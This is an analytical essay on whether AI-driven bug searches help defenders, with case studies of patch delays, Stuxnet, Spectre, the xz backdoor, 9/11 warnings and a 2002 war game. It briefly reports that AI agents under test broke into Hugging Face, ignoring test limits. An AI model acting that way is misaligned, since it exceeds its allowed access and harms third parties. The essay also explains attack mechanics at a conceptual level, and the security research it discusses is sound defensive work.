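Estimates of how quickly attackers use published flaws differ widely. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026, and has fallen further since the summer, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Bloomberg that the average time to exploit a flaw had dropped from 72 hours to 24. The two firms must be measuring different things, because if half of all delays are at least 80 days, the average is at least 40 days. Both report that attackers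 are getting faster, by a third according to VulnCheck and by two-thirds according to Recorded Future.

Installation is slower than either. The IBM and Red Hat report cites one study in which organisations took 54.81 days on average to fix serious flaws in applications and their programming interfaces, and another that found a half-life of 358 days for flaws in third-party components. If removal follows a steady exponential decline, which is an assumption, the fraction of those flaws still present after $t$ days is

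$$2^{-t/358}.$$

After 80 days, VulnCheck's median time to exploitation, that is 86 per cent. After two years it is still 24 per cent.

### Organisations that patch late and devices that nobody patches

Slow patching can be a sensible choice for a firm that attackers have no reason to target. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call firms that depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates late "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 40 per cent of businesses used two-factor authentication and 32 per cent had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The share that actually applies updates that quickly may be lower.

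Murphy and Stone argue that these firms have been safe mainly because there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Like Irregular, they expect cheaper attacks to end that protection. They add that AI produces exploits sooner, so a firm that catches up with today's best defenders may still be too slow.

Murphy and Stone object that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes a defender who responds to danger by investing more. Many firms increase their spending only after a successful attack, so they may never reach the favourable end of the curve, however good the tools become. Murphy and Stone accept that small firms get some protection from large ones, for example when they use Apple's devices or Google's servers, but many also run software of their own that nobody else will fix, such as the wholesaler's order page.

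Even careful owners of industrial controllers and medical devices may have no fix to install. A hospital cannot rewrite the software in an infusion pump and has to wait for the manufacturer. Clubic describes the XWEB EVO, a Copeland-brand controller that runs supermarket refrigeration. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, one of which gives an attacker complete control with a single request and no password. The first attempt to exploit them reached VulnCheck's decoy machines an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US vulnerability database. Copeland has issued no fixes for these controllers since March, so a supermarket can only take the device off the public internet and plan to replace it.

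French investigators found that the attackers who sabotaged refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets had compromised XWEB controllers, among other equipment. France attributes the operation to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck says the attempts on its decoys came from unrelated opportunists.

Rescorla's argument against looking for bugs is strongest when no fix is coming, because publishing a flaw then helps attackers immediately and helps only those owners who hear about it and disconnect the device. Keeping quiet would have protected the supermarkets only if nobody else could find the flaws, which is unlikely when the attacker is a government with its own AI tools. More searching therefore gives defenders better information about these systems but no quick way to use it.

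### When the patch does the damage

An owner who tests a patch before installing it leaves the flaw open in the meantime. If testing would take $d$ days, an attacker has a chance $p$ of breaking in on each of them, and an untested patch has a chance $q$ of causing an outage that testing would have prevented, it is better to install immediately when

$$p \times d \times C_{breach} > q \times C_{outage},$$

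where the two $C$s are the costs of a break-in and an outage. Suppose testing a patch for a payments system takes ten days, a break-in would cost $50 million and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each day, and an untested patch has a 5 per cent chance of causing an outage that costs $20 million. Waiting risks $500,000 and hurrying risks $1 million, so the bank should test. If attackers start using the flaw and the daily chance rises to 1 per cent, waiting risks $5 million and the bank should install the patch at once. In practice nobody knows these probabilities with any precision, and the Observer columnist points out that people therefore make mistakes in both directions.

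Within one week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the NSA, leading many people to suspect that American institutions were hurrying too much. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the outages on organisations patching and upgrading old systems at the same time. Senator Mark Warner and the former NSA official Anne Neuberger gave similar explanations in a Financial Times article, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

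The evidence for most of the individual cases is weak. In a preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a software defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity. The FAA's ground stop began when maintenance on telecommunications lines overwhelmed old routers. Apple blamed an internal update but did not say it was a security fix. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

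Only the NSA's outage has a documented link to a security patch. Clayton said some systems had not come back up as expected after the PHP update. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption. The NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. The case shows that a security patch can disable an important network, but not that more testing would have prevented it.

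When a break-in could be catastrophic, the inequality favours acting immediately, almost whatever the outage costs. Instead of installing an untested patch, an owner can switch the exposed system off until the patch is ready, as the three agencies advised for PHP. This works for a web server, but a hospital or power station may be unable to go even a day without the system.

### How much AI patches and automatic updates help

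AI models also write patches, in companies as well as in contests like DARPA's. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks in the spring of 2026. That is over three times as many as maintainers had patched in the entire Glasswing record by November, although Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure.

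If that is right, drafting the patch is no longer the slow step when one organisation owns the code and can approve changes itself. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 2,100 patches were correct, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. A maintainer who receives a draft patch with each report still has to read both.

Automatic updates shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation. Most Firefox users need only restart the browser to get a new version, and phones that their makers still support update in much the same way. Schneier's condition is therefore easiest to meet for the software that Mozilla writes about, while the XWEB controller doesn't meet it at all. Automatic delivery also spreads a bad update as fast as a good one, as happened with CrowdStrike's in 2024, so a company that relies on it needs to release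 updates in stages and be able to undo them.

Attackers never use most of the backlog. VulnCheck finds that they exploit about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, a share that has stayed stable. If the number of published flaws doubled and that share held, the number of exploited flaws would also double, but the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities showed no increase by July. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, argues that the number of bugs fixed in an update is misleading because some are much easier to exploit than others.

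In June, CISA dropped fixed deadlines for repairs and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already exploiting and with machines that face the internet. This is a good use of limited time against ordinary crime, where attacks on the first few victims warn everyone else. It helps less against a rogue that needs to succeed only once, because nobody has exploited its chosen flaw before and the machine it wants may not face the internet.

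## Would a search have found the attacks that nobody had modelled?

The machines that attackers sabotaged at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, were probably not internet-facing either. Stuxnet, the malware they used, became public in 2010. It succeeded partly because the plant's threat model left out most of what it did, and an AI that searched the same model more thoroughly might have missed the same things. To judge how often that would happen, we can check, for each past attack, what the defender's model contained, what the attack used, and whether a thorough search of that model would have found the attack.

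### What Stuxnet used

Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges, whose fragile rotors normally spin at 63,000 revolutions a minute. Engineers use Windows machines to program the small industrial computers, called controllers, that manage the valves and rotor speeds. Plants often keep those Windows machines off outside networks, a precaution called an air gap.

Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) counts four Windows flaws that Stuxnet exploited before Microsoft had patched them. A search like Mozilla's would have had a good chance of finding all four. Two were hardly secret, though people usually call all four zero-days. Other malware had been using one since November 2008, and a security magazine published details of the other in April 2009. Microsoft patched those two in August and September 2010.

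But repairing Windows would not have been enough to protect Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes two versions of Stuxnet that popular accounts often merge. The earlier one did not use the new Windows exploits. Someone had to install it directly or pass an engineer a USB stick with an infected configuration file. Once in the controllers, it closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that neither the operators nor their alarm software would detect the rise.

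The later version had the Windows exploits and attacked the rotor speeds. It needed no recording because it suspended the program that would have updated the speeds on screen.

Both versions of Stuxnet used the controllers' legitimate features and did not exploit a software bug in them. Langner argues that in industrial control systems "the worst vulnerabilities are not bugs, they are features". The plant could have remained open to attack even if a search for bugs in the controllers had found none.

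Stuxnet combined four kinds of weakness:

- **Flaws inside the model that defenders missed.** The Windows flaws were ordinary bugs in software that everyone knew could have bugs.
- **Failures in a layer beneath the model.** Operators judged the centrifuges by readings that came through the controllers, and the attackers ran the controllers.
- **Abuse of trusted people or suppliers.** Langner says contractors unknowingly carried Stuxnet into the plant on their own equipment (Symantec had offered a similar account as speculation). The attackers also used certificates stolen from two hardware companies to make their drivers look legitimate.
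- **Aims the defender had not considered.** Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out early and frustrate the engineers, not to destroy the plant in one go.

AI search helps most with the missed flaws, as the Firefox results show. How much it helps with the other three depends on whether anyone directs it at them.

In 2007 somebody uploaded the earlier version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. No antivirus company understood what it was. The file looked much like a normal project for Siemens controllers, and Langner says recognising it would have taken great effort from someone looking for exactly this kind of attack, which was "out of everybody's imagination at the time". A current AI model that took the file apart might well notice that it replays old sensor readings, which is hard to explain innocently. But somebody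 would have to pay for the model to examine a great many files that nobody suspects.

### When the hardware breaks its specification

Anyone who checks a program assumes that the computer will run it as the manual describes. Rowhammer and Spectre, both discovered in the 2010s, showed that this assumption was false for most computers in use.

Rowhammer is a flaw in ordinary memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge and arrange the bits in rows. In 2014 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write, just by reading other data. The next year, researchers at Google used the effect to take full control of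 a Linux machine from an ordinary program.

Spectre, which researchers announced in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing. Suppose a program holds a table of 16 entries and checks that any requested position is below 16 before looking it up. An attacker can read the memory beyond the table in four steps:

1. The attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
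2. The attacker asks for position 1,000. While the check is still running, the processor guesses that it will pass and reads whatever secret byte is stored there.
3. The program uses that byte to choose one of 256 places in a second table, and the processor copies that place into its cache, a small store of recently used data. The check then fails and the processor cancels the work, but the copy stays in the cache.
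4. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the byte.

The program has no mistake in it. A student could prove that it never returns anything from outside the table, and the proof would be correct for the machine as the manual describes it. A search of the source code would not have found Rowhammer or Spectre, however much computing power it had.

A search of the processor's design might have found Spectre. The manufacturer knew how the processor guessed ahead and how its cache worked, so someone who asked whether cancelled work could leave a trace that another program can measure could have found the answer there. But the manual specified only correct results, not timing, so a processor that leaked secrets this way still met its specification. After 2018, researchers knew what to look for and soon found many related leaks. AI search should be good at that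 follow-up work, because the same check can be repeated on every other design.

Rowhammer is harder for a computer search to find. A memory chip's logical design doesn't show electrical disturbance between cells, so somebody has to model the electronics or test real chips. Manufacturers had long known that neighbouring cells could disturb one another, but had treated this as a reliability problem. An AI could have suggested that an attacker might cause the disturbance on purpose. Confirming it, though, takes physical tests on each kind of chip, and those tests don't speed up in proportion to the defender's computing power.

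### The maintainer who planted a backdoor

xz is a compression program whose library many Linux systems include. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending it small, useful improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed from public records. In 2022 several other people, probably invented, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 they were publishing releases.

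In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of the compression library with a backdoor. On affected machines that accepted remote logins, it let the attacker run commands without logging in. Most of the backdoor was in the public source code, disguised as test files. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, so nobody expected these to be readable. The script that extracted and installed the hidden code was only in the packaged download that Linux distributors build from.

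Andres Freund, a developer who describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. A memory-checking tool had also been reporting errors. By the time he found the backdoor, the affected versions had reached few systems apart from pre-release ones.

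The usual checks would have done little, since Jia Tan controlled several of them. Collin confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the affected packages, so their signatures were valid. Google fuzzed xz automatically, but in March 2023 Jia Tan had arranged to receive the bug reports. That July, Jia Tan also switched off, in the fuzzed version only, a feature that the backdoor would later use. That change may have been innocent at the time, according to the *Timeline*. Even so, it shows that any search by a project's own maintainers is vulnerable, because an attacker among them can decide what the search covers and who reads the results.

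An AI that read only the public source would have found some unreadable test files and no script to extract code from them. A better search would compare the packaged download with the source, which would reveal the extra script. But many legitimate files of that type also appear only in the package, so the AI would have had to detect that this one differed from its usual form.

Defenders can also examine the compiled program. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares two compiled versions, has a language model describe every function that changed, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how sensitive its behaviour is. The model then reads the highest-scoring functions and judges whether the update is malicious. In a case study on xz, the backdoor's functions received high scores. This is encouraging, but the attack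 had been public for more than a year and everyone involved knew what to look for.

Udeshi and colleagues also planted three kinds of malware in six open-source programs. In the best results, the system caught 64 per cent of the infected updates, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. The share caught ranged from 75 per cent for gzip to 41 per cent for tar, and an attacker can choose which program to infect.

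The 98 per cent overstates how well the system would work in practice, because three-quarters of the updates in the test were infected. The figures imply about four false alarms in 98 clean updates. If one real update in 10,000 were malicious, the system would raise roughly 400 false alarms for every malicious update, and would have only a 64 per cent chance of catching that update.

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, February 2026) reports similar results for agents that had no earlier version of the program to compare. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 per cent of the tasks, although the backdoors were fairly obvious. Across all the models, 28 per cent of the checks on clean programs produced a false report. Grabowski and colleagues think practical use would require a rate below 0.001 per cent.

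One failure is worrying for a different reason, because the search reached the backdoor. A network program had been changed to run any command hidden in a certain kind of message. Opus 4.6 found the exact function and detected it running a command, but classified this as a normal feature and never checked where the command came from.

These scores are out of date. A later leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, ranks Opus 4.6 second, and the models that solved Zero Energy at the end of 2026 are much stronger. Better models should miss fewer planted backdoors, but an attacker with access to the same models can rewrite a backdoor until they no longer detect it.

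AI can examine people's behaviour as well as their code. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) uses language models to look for warning signs such as unusual promotions to maintainer and too little review of changes. It reports a series of security risks among the 66 important Debian packages it examined. Such a system could have flagged xz in 2022 as a project with one exhausted maintainer and a newcomer who was quickly gaining power. It could not easily have told Jia Tan from an honest volunteer, because Jia Tan spent two years doing the work an honest volunteer would do. The method therefore seems useful for flagging projects for extra review, but it would be a bad basis for accusing someone.

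Freund found the backdoor by investigating why a login was half a second too slow, before he had any theory about backdoors. An AI could search in a similar way, measuring the speed and memory use of every new release and investigating anything it can't explain, without having to imagine the attack first. This would catch careless attackers more reliably than careful ones. The delay came from the way the backdoor searched through memory, and a better programmer might have avoided it.

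### When the attacker wants something else

The wholesaler's threat model covers thieves who want customer records or a ransom. A rival might instead change the delivery address on one order in fifty, so that customers gradually decide the wholesaler is unreliable. The owner would probably blame the courier. Every change would go through the normal order system, and a scan for stolen data would find nothing.

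Natanz was in a similar position. Its centrifuges had always broken often, so Iran had built a protection system that isolated failing machines while the rest kept running. A few more failures would have looked normal. The system could tolerate accidents, but Langner notes that such systems were never designed to withstand a deliberate attack through the computers that run them.

Threat models can also omit possible attackers. In July 2026, AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face. Before then, probably few companies had listed another firm's experiment as a likely source of attack.

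AI models can easily suggest unusual aims an attacker might have, but checking those suggestions is difficult. A model that reports a memory bug can write a test that crashes the program, but no test shows that a rival would care enough to alter delivery addresses. An owner with 500 of these suggestions has to decide which ones to spend money on.

Langner describes how attackers narrow the list by starting with the physical damage they could do, using engineers' studies of how a plant might fail, and then working back to the controllers that could cause it. Defenders can do the same. The fragility of centrifuge rotors was common knowledge, and relatively few systems at Natanz could overload them. An AI with the plant's safety studies and control programs could trace each kind of damage back to every command that might produce it, whatever the attacker's reason. That would cover the rotor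 attack even if nobody had thought of Stuxnet. This method works less well for harms that no engineer has written down, such as a shop's slow loss of reputation.

### New classes or new combinations

One side of the argument about novelty holds that nobody can list a new class of attack before somebody conceives it. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, an essay in the form of a dialogue, explains why designers are so often surprised. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about $10^{2400}$ possible messages, and $10^{100}$ of them make it do something its designer never intended. Random messages would hit one of these about once in

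$$\frac{10^{2400}}{10^{100}} = 10^{2300}$$

tries, so the program will never misbehave by accident. An adversary who understands the program can go straight to one of the rare messages.

A defender's AI can look for those rare messages too, so the example doesn't count against search itself. It does show that a long record of safe operation is little evidence of safety against deliberate attack. The essay also criticises imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time, and advises defenders to examine the assumptions behind their belief that the system is safe. For example, storing only a scrambled form of each password that can't practically be unscrambled is better than hiding the password file more cleverly, because the system's safety then no longer depends on nobody reading the file.

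An AI could also search a design's assumptions by reading the design and asking what would happen if each one were false. For example, it could ask what would happen if the pressure reading didn't come from the sensor, if the packaged download didn't match the source, or if cancelled work left a trace. These questions lead towards Stuxnet, xz and Spectre respectively, and nobody needs to know the attacks to ask them, although they are easy to write now that the attacks are known. The most important assumptions are often unwritten, and no test shows that a list of them is complete. Some also can't be dropped, because every program has to trust some processor.

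The other side holds that damaging attacks mostly recombine known parts. Stuxnet supports this well. According to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, security specialists had noticed some of its Windows flaws as early as 2008, but could not have been certain how they would combine. Spectre combined speculative execution with cache timing, which cryptographers had studied for years, and several teams discovered it independently at about the same time. Jia Tan combined an old confidence trick with some clever programming.

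Attack-graph software can combine known steps into attacks once somebody has written the steps down, so finding the combinations is not the main obstacle when every part is known. With Spectre, people knew that timing could reveal what was in the cache, but they hadn't written down that work the processor had cancelled could put a secret there. Once the model includes that step, the rest of the attack is easy to find. So both sides are partly right, because an attack can consist almost entirely of familiar parts and still stay hidden until somebody describes the missing one.

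Mozilla rejects the prediction that future AI models will find entirely new forms of vulnerability, and points out that elite humans could have found every bug that AI has found in Firefox. This is weak evidence that AI won't find new classes, because Rowhammer and Spectre were new classes of attack and elite humans found them.

Mozilla's reasoning about comprehensible modules also covers only the browser. In January 2018 Mozilla had to make Firefox's clocks less precise because a web page could use Spectre to read private data. The fault was in the processor, so Mozilla could not have prevented it by dividing up Firefox's code more carefully.

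None of the best-documented AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 is clearly a new class of attack. The flaws found in Firefox and curl were mostly new instances of familiar errors, the PHP exploit built on a warning from 2004, and the models got through Zero Energy with the help of a misconfigured router.

This is some evidence for the recombination view, but the searches were not designed to find anything else. Both Mozilla's system and DARPA's contest required a model to show the program misbehaving. A model that found something like Spectre could not have met this requirement, because the program behaves correctly and the secret leaks only through timing.

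A fairer test would use a model whose training data ended before a known class of attack was discovered. Researchers could take a model trained only on text from before 2017, give it the processor manuals of the time, and ask how one program might learn another's secrets. If it described Spectre, defenders would have good reason to expect AI to find some new classes before attackers do. A failure would be weaker evidence, because a model trained on newer text and with better methods might still succeed.

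## Why are attacks that someone had imagined still not prevented?

Defenders sometimes fail to prevent an attack that someone had imagined because the people in charge give the idea little weight, as American agencies did with hijacked aircraft before September 2001, or because the rules of a test exclude it, as happened in an American war game in 2002. An AI model that thinks of more attacks helps only when nobody has thought of the attack already. Even if a model had described Spectre in 2016, the description would have protected nobody until a processor company took it seriously and paid for changes.

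### Aircraft as weapons before 2001

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the US government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. But *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, also describes many people who had imagined something similar to the attacks. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner that they may have meant to crash into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies received a report, which they could not confirm, that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center.

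Some officials went further and worked through what would happen. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but would need the president to give them rules on when to shoot, and had no way to ask him. The exercise ended without a clear solution, about three years before the September 11 attacks.

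The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came closest to describing the September 11 attacks in advance. In August 1999, its intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main ways Osama bin Laden's followers might use a plane. The analysts judged it unlikely because they wrongly assumed the attackers would want to free prisoners, and hijackers who killed themselves could not bargain for a release.

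The military command that defends North American airspace also considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon. Planners dropped the idea early on because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

"Failure of imagination" is a slightly misleading name for what the 9/11 commissioners found, since they wrote that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". Officials did underestimate the scale. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks. Even Clarke, trying to persuade his superiors of the danger in a note a week beforehand, asked them to imagine hundreds of dead, not thousands. But the larger failure was that no agency turned the idea into tasks and assigned them.

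The commission wanted to make imagination routine, and thought that intelligence agencies already had a method for it. Since Pearl Harbor they had learned to guard against surprise attacks in four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch one.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where possible.
4. Build defences against those possibilities, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

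The commissioners believed that applying the first step to aircraft would soon have shown that the plotters' main difficulty was finding someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The head of the CIA received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". This news had no effect on the warning system, because nobody had told analysts to look for such signs. The commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

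### Signals and noise

Flight training looks like an obvious sign to anyone who knows about the attack that followed. The commissioners acknowledged this risk of hindsight by quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 history of Pearl Harbor is the classic account of missed warnings. Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had plenty of signals of the Japanese attack in 1941, but they were buried in noise, meaning information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after an attack, but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand.

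In late 1941 American officials knew that an attack was coming and thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. Intercepted messages also showed Japanese interest in Hawaii, but those messages stood out only later. Clarke defended the officials of 2001 on similar grounds. He testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings.

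Wohlstetter's account is a serious objection to blaming individuals. It also counts against the idea that defenders mostly need more suggestions, because each scenario that turns out to be irrelevant adds to the noise. The account is a weaker defence of the agencies as a whole, because the commission's complaint was that they had never decided which signals to look for, and an analyst with a list of ten signs can ignore most of a hundred thousand reports.

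### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisations run exercises partly to find out which neglected worries they should take seriously. This works only if the exercise allows the feared event to happen.

In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million war game set in 2007 with more than 13,500 service members. It combined computer simulation with real troops and aircraft. A blue force representing the United States played against a red force representing a hostile commander in the Persian Gulf. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, chose retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead the red side and announced beforehand that the game was "free play" and that red could win.

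*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials to describe what happened next. Blue issued an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that war was coming anyway and decided to strike first. When the blue fleet came within range, his forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying planes that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed blue's ships. The missiles overwhelmed the fleet's defensive radar system. In five or ten minutes, by Van Riper's account, red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships.

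Blue's own analysts had described much of this attack beforehand, but their commanders made no use of it. Van Riper's secret report on the game, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), quotes a pre-game intelligence assessment that red's aircraft were training to hit a valuable American ship with air-launched and surface-launched weapons at nearly the same moment. On 26 July red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the planes it would use, and blue did not react. Blue's database also described how Van Riper sent sensitive orders by courier to avoid interception. Even so, the staff assessing blue's attacks on red's communications assumed that he would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could listen to.

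The loss of the fleet threatened the rest of the game. Paratroopers and marines were waiting to make a real landing, and Kernan had some of the aircraft for only 36 hours. He told the controllers to refloat the simulated ships. According to Van Riper's report, which differs slightly, the controllers worked out how many ships blue needed to carry on, then ruled that red had destroyed only four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

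From 29 July the controllers increasingly told red what to do. They ordered it to switch on air-defence radars so that blue could find and destroy them, and forbade it to fire on the aircraft bringing in troops. When blue did not have enough strength to take four disputed islands, the controllers made red's troops on two of the islands surrender. Blue also failed to find the commander that Van Riper was playing, so the controllers scripted the character's location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper himself had already stopped commanding six days into the game, and stayed on as an adviser.

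The refusal to let red use nerve gas shows how easily an exercise can exclude an attack that everyone has thought of. The controllers first told Van Riper that gas did not fit his character, although the character was described as willing to use it in his official profile. Later they said that blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. Kernan gave reporters a third reason, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). In a real war, he said, American troops would have waited for the gas to clear or landed somewhere else, but in the game they had neither the time nor another training area. That is a reasonable excuse for keeping gas out of a live landing, but the landing therefore did not test what blue would do against gas.

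The controllers refused to let terrorists in the game shoot down one of blue's aircraft because the computer that tracked blue's deployment was short of memory and its run could not be stopped or changed. Real operations had caused the memory shortage.

### Whether the restart was legitimate

Kernan defended the restart by arguing that Millennium Challenge was an experiment to study new ways of fighting, while Van Riper had treated it as an exercise to see who would win. Kernan also had a point about the sinking. Real ships in the game had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match, so the fleet sat within sight of the shore when it would normally have fought from over the horizon. Staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept shooting at civilian traffic. The navy complained to Kernan that it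 never fought that way.

But the simulation also helped blue. Van Riper calculated that blue had fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. So neither side's success is good evidence of how a real battle would have gone. Blue's failure to act on what its own analysts knew is better evidence, because it didn't depend on the ships' simulated positions.

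In September Kernan "emphatically" denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the game "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But Zenko found that the report also conceded that controllers had limited red's freedom "to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a blue victory. Van Riper called the game "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove".

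The final report largely agrees with Van Riper on the facts, and the remaining dispute is over what they mean. Restarting the game seems defensible, because ending it would have wasted two years of planning and left thousands of troops with nothing to do. B. B. Bell, the general commanding blue, called the sinking a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson", and later set up at least 20 red teams of his own. Treating the scripted part as a test was much less defensible. Van Riper wrote that it was hard to see how anyone could use a scripted event to assess the command's ideas. Kernan may have partly agreed, since he said only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward.

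Security tests have similar rules, also for good reasons. If the wholesaler hires someone to attack its network, the contract will probably forbid tricking the clerk, touching the courier's systems or doing anything during the Christmas rush. A clean result applies only to the attacks the contract allowed. Real attackers ignore such limits, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Ten thousand small risks

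An agency that took every imagined attack seriously would still have to choose which ones to spend money on. Suppose it has 10,000 scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or a little under 10 per cent. Over ten years it is 63 per cent.

Suppose each of these attacks would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss from each is $100,000 a year, so a defence that costs $1 million a year isn't worth buying, and an official who rejects all 10,000 proposals is right every time. If the agency bought every defence, it would spend $10 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion a year. When one of the attacks does happen, investigators will find the rejected proposal and ask why nobody acted on it.

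A longer list of possible attacks doesn't help. Suppose an AI model adds 90,000 scenarios that are, on average, a hundred times less likely than those already listed. The agency now has ten times as many to consider, but the new ones account for less than one percentage point of additional yearly risk. Spending an hour on each new one would take an analyst about 50 years.

The agency can do better by looking for defences that work against several scenarios. A strong cockpit door keeps out hijackers whether they want to take hostages, free prisoners or crash the plane into a target. If one measure blocks 500 of the 10,000 scenarios, it is worth up to $50 million a year, although no single scenario would justify spending that much. The 9/11 commissioners thought that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have led to stronger doors, air marshals on domestic flights and different training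 for crews, most of which would also help against other hijackings.

Watching for signs takes even fewer resources. Suppose each scenario has two independent signs that always appear when there is a plot, and that each appear in 1 per cent of years when there isn't. Seeing one sign raises the probability of a plot from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and seeing both raises it to about 1 in 11. Across the whole list, the agency would see about 200 single false alarms a year, but both signs of a scenario would appear together by chance only about once. It can therefore wait until both appear before investigating most scenarios thoroughly. Real signs are rarely this reliable or independent, and an attacker who knows them will try to avoid them. An AI system that plans inside a computer might never need to do anything as visible as taking a flying lesson.

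The calculation also changes if the harm is catastrophic. If an attack would do $100 trillion of damage, a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of it is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which would justify spending heavily on that scenario alone. But nobody can tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance by looking at past events, and the lower chance would justify only a hundredth of the spending.

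### What AI can do besides adding to the list

AI would be more useful if it could rank the scenarios. If 100 of the 10,000 carry half of the total risk, each of those 100 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in a year and an expected loss of $5 million. A $1 million defence against any one of them is well worth its price if the agency can identify them.

Current models may not rank well without help. Claude, for example, rated many more software vulnerabilities high or critical than the software's maintainers did. A ranking of rare attacks would be even harder to check, because those 100 scenarios would together produce only about one attack every 20 years. Models can more easily judge the parts of a scenario that people can verify, such as what equipment it needs, how many people have the skills, and whether a particular alarm would go off.

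Any trial of AI-generated scenarios should therefore measure more than whether they include the right attack, a test the FAA would have passed in 1999. A better trial would have a model and a group of experts each rank scenarios under a limited budget for defences, seal both lists, and compare them with the attacks of the following years. It should merge near-duplicates before counting, since a model asked for 10,000 plots may repeat the same one with many different buildings. It should also use attacks that happened after the model's training, because every current model's training data includes accounts of September 2001.

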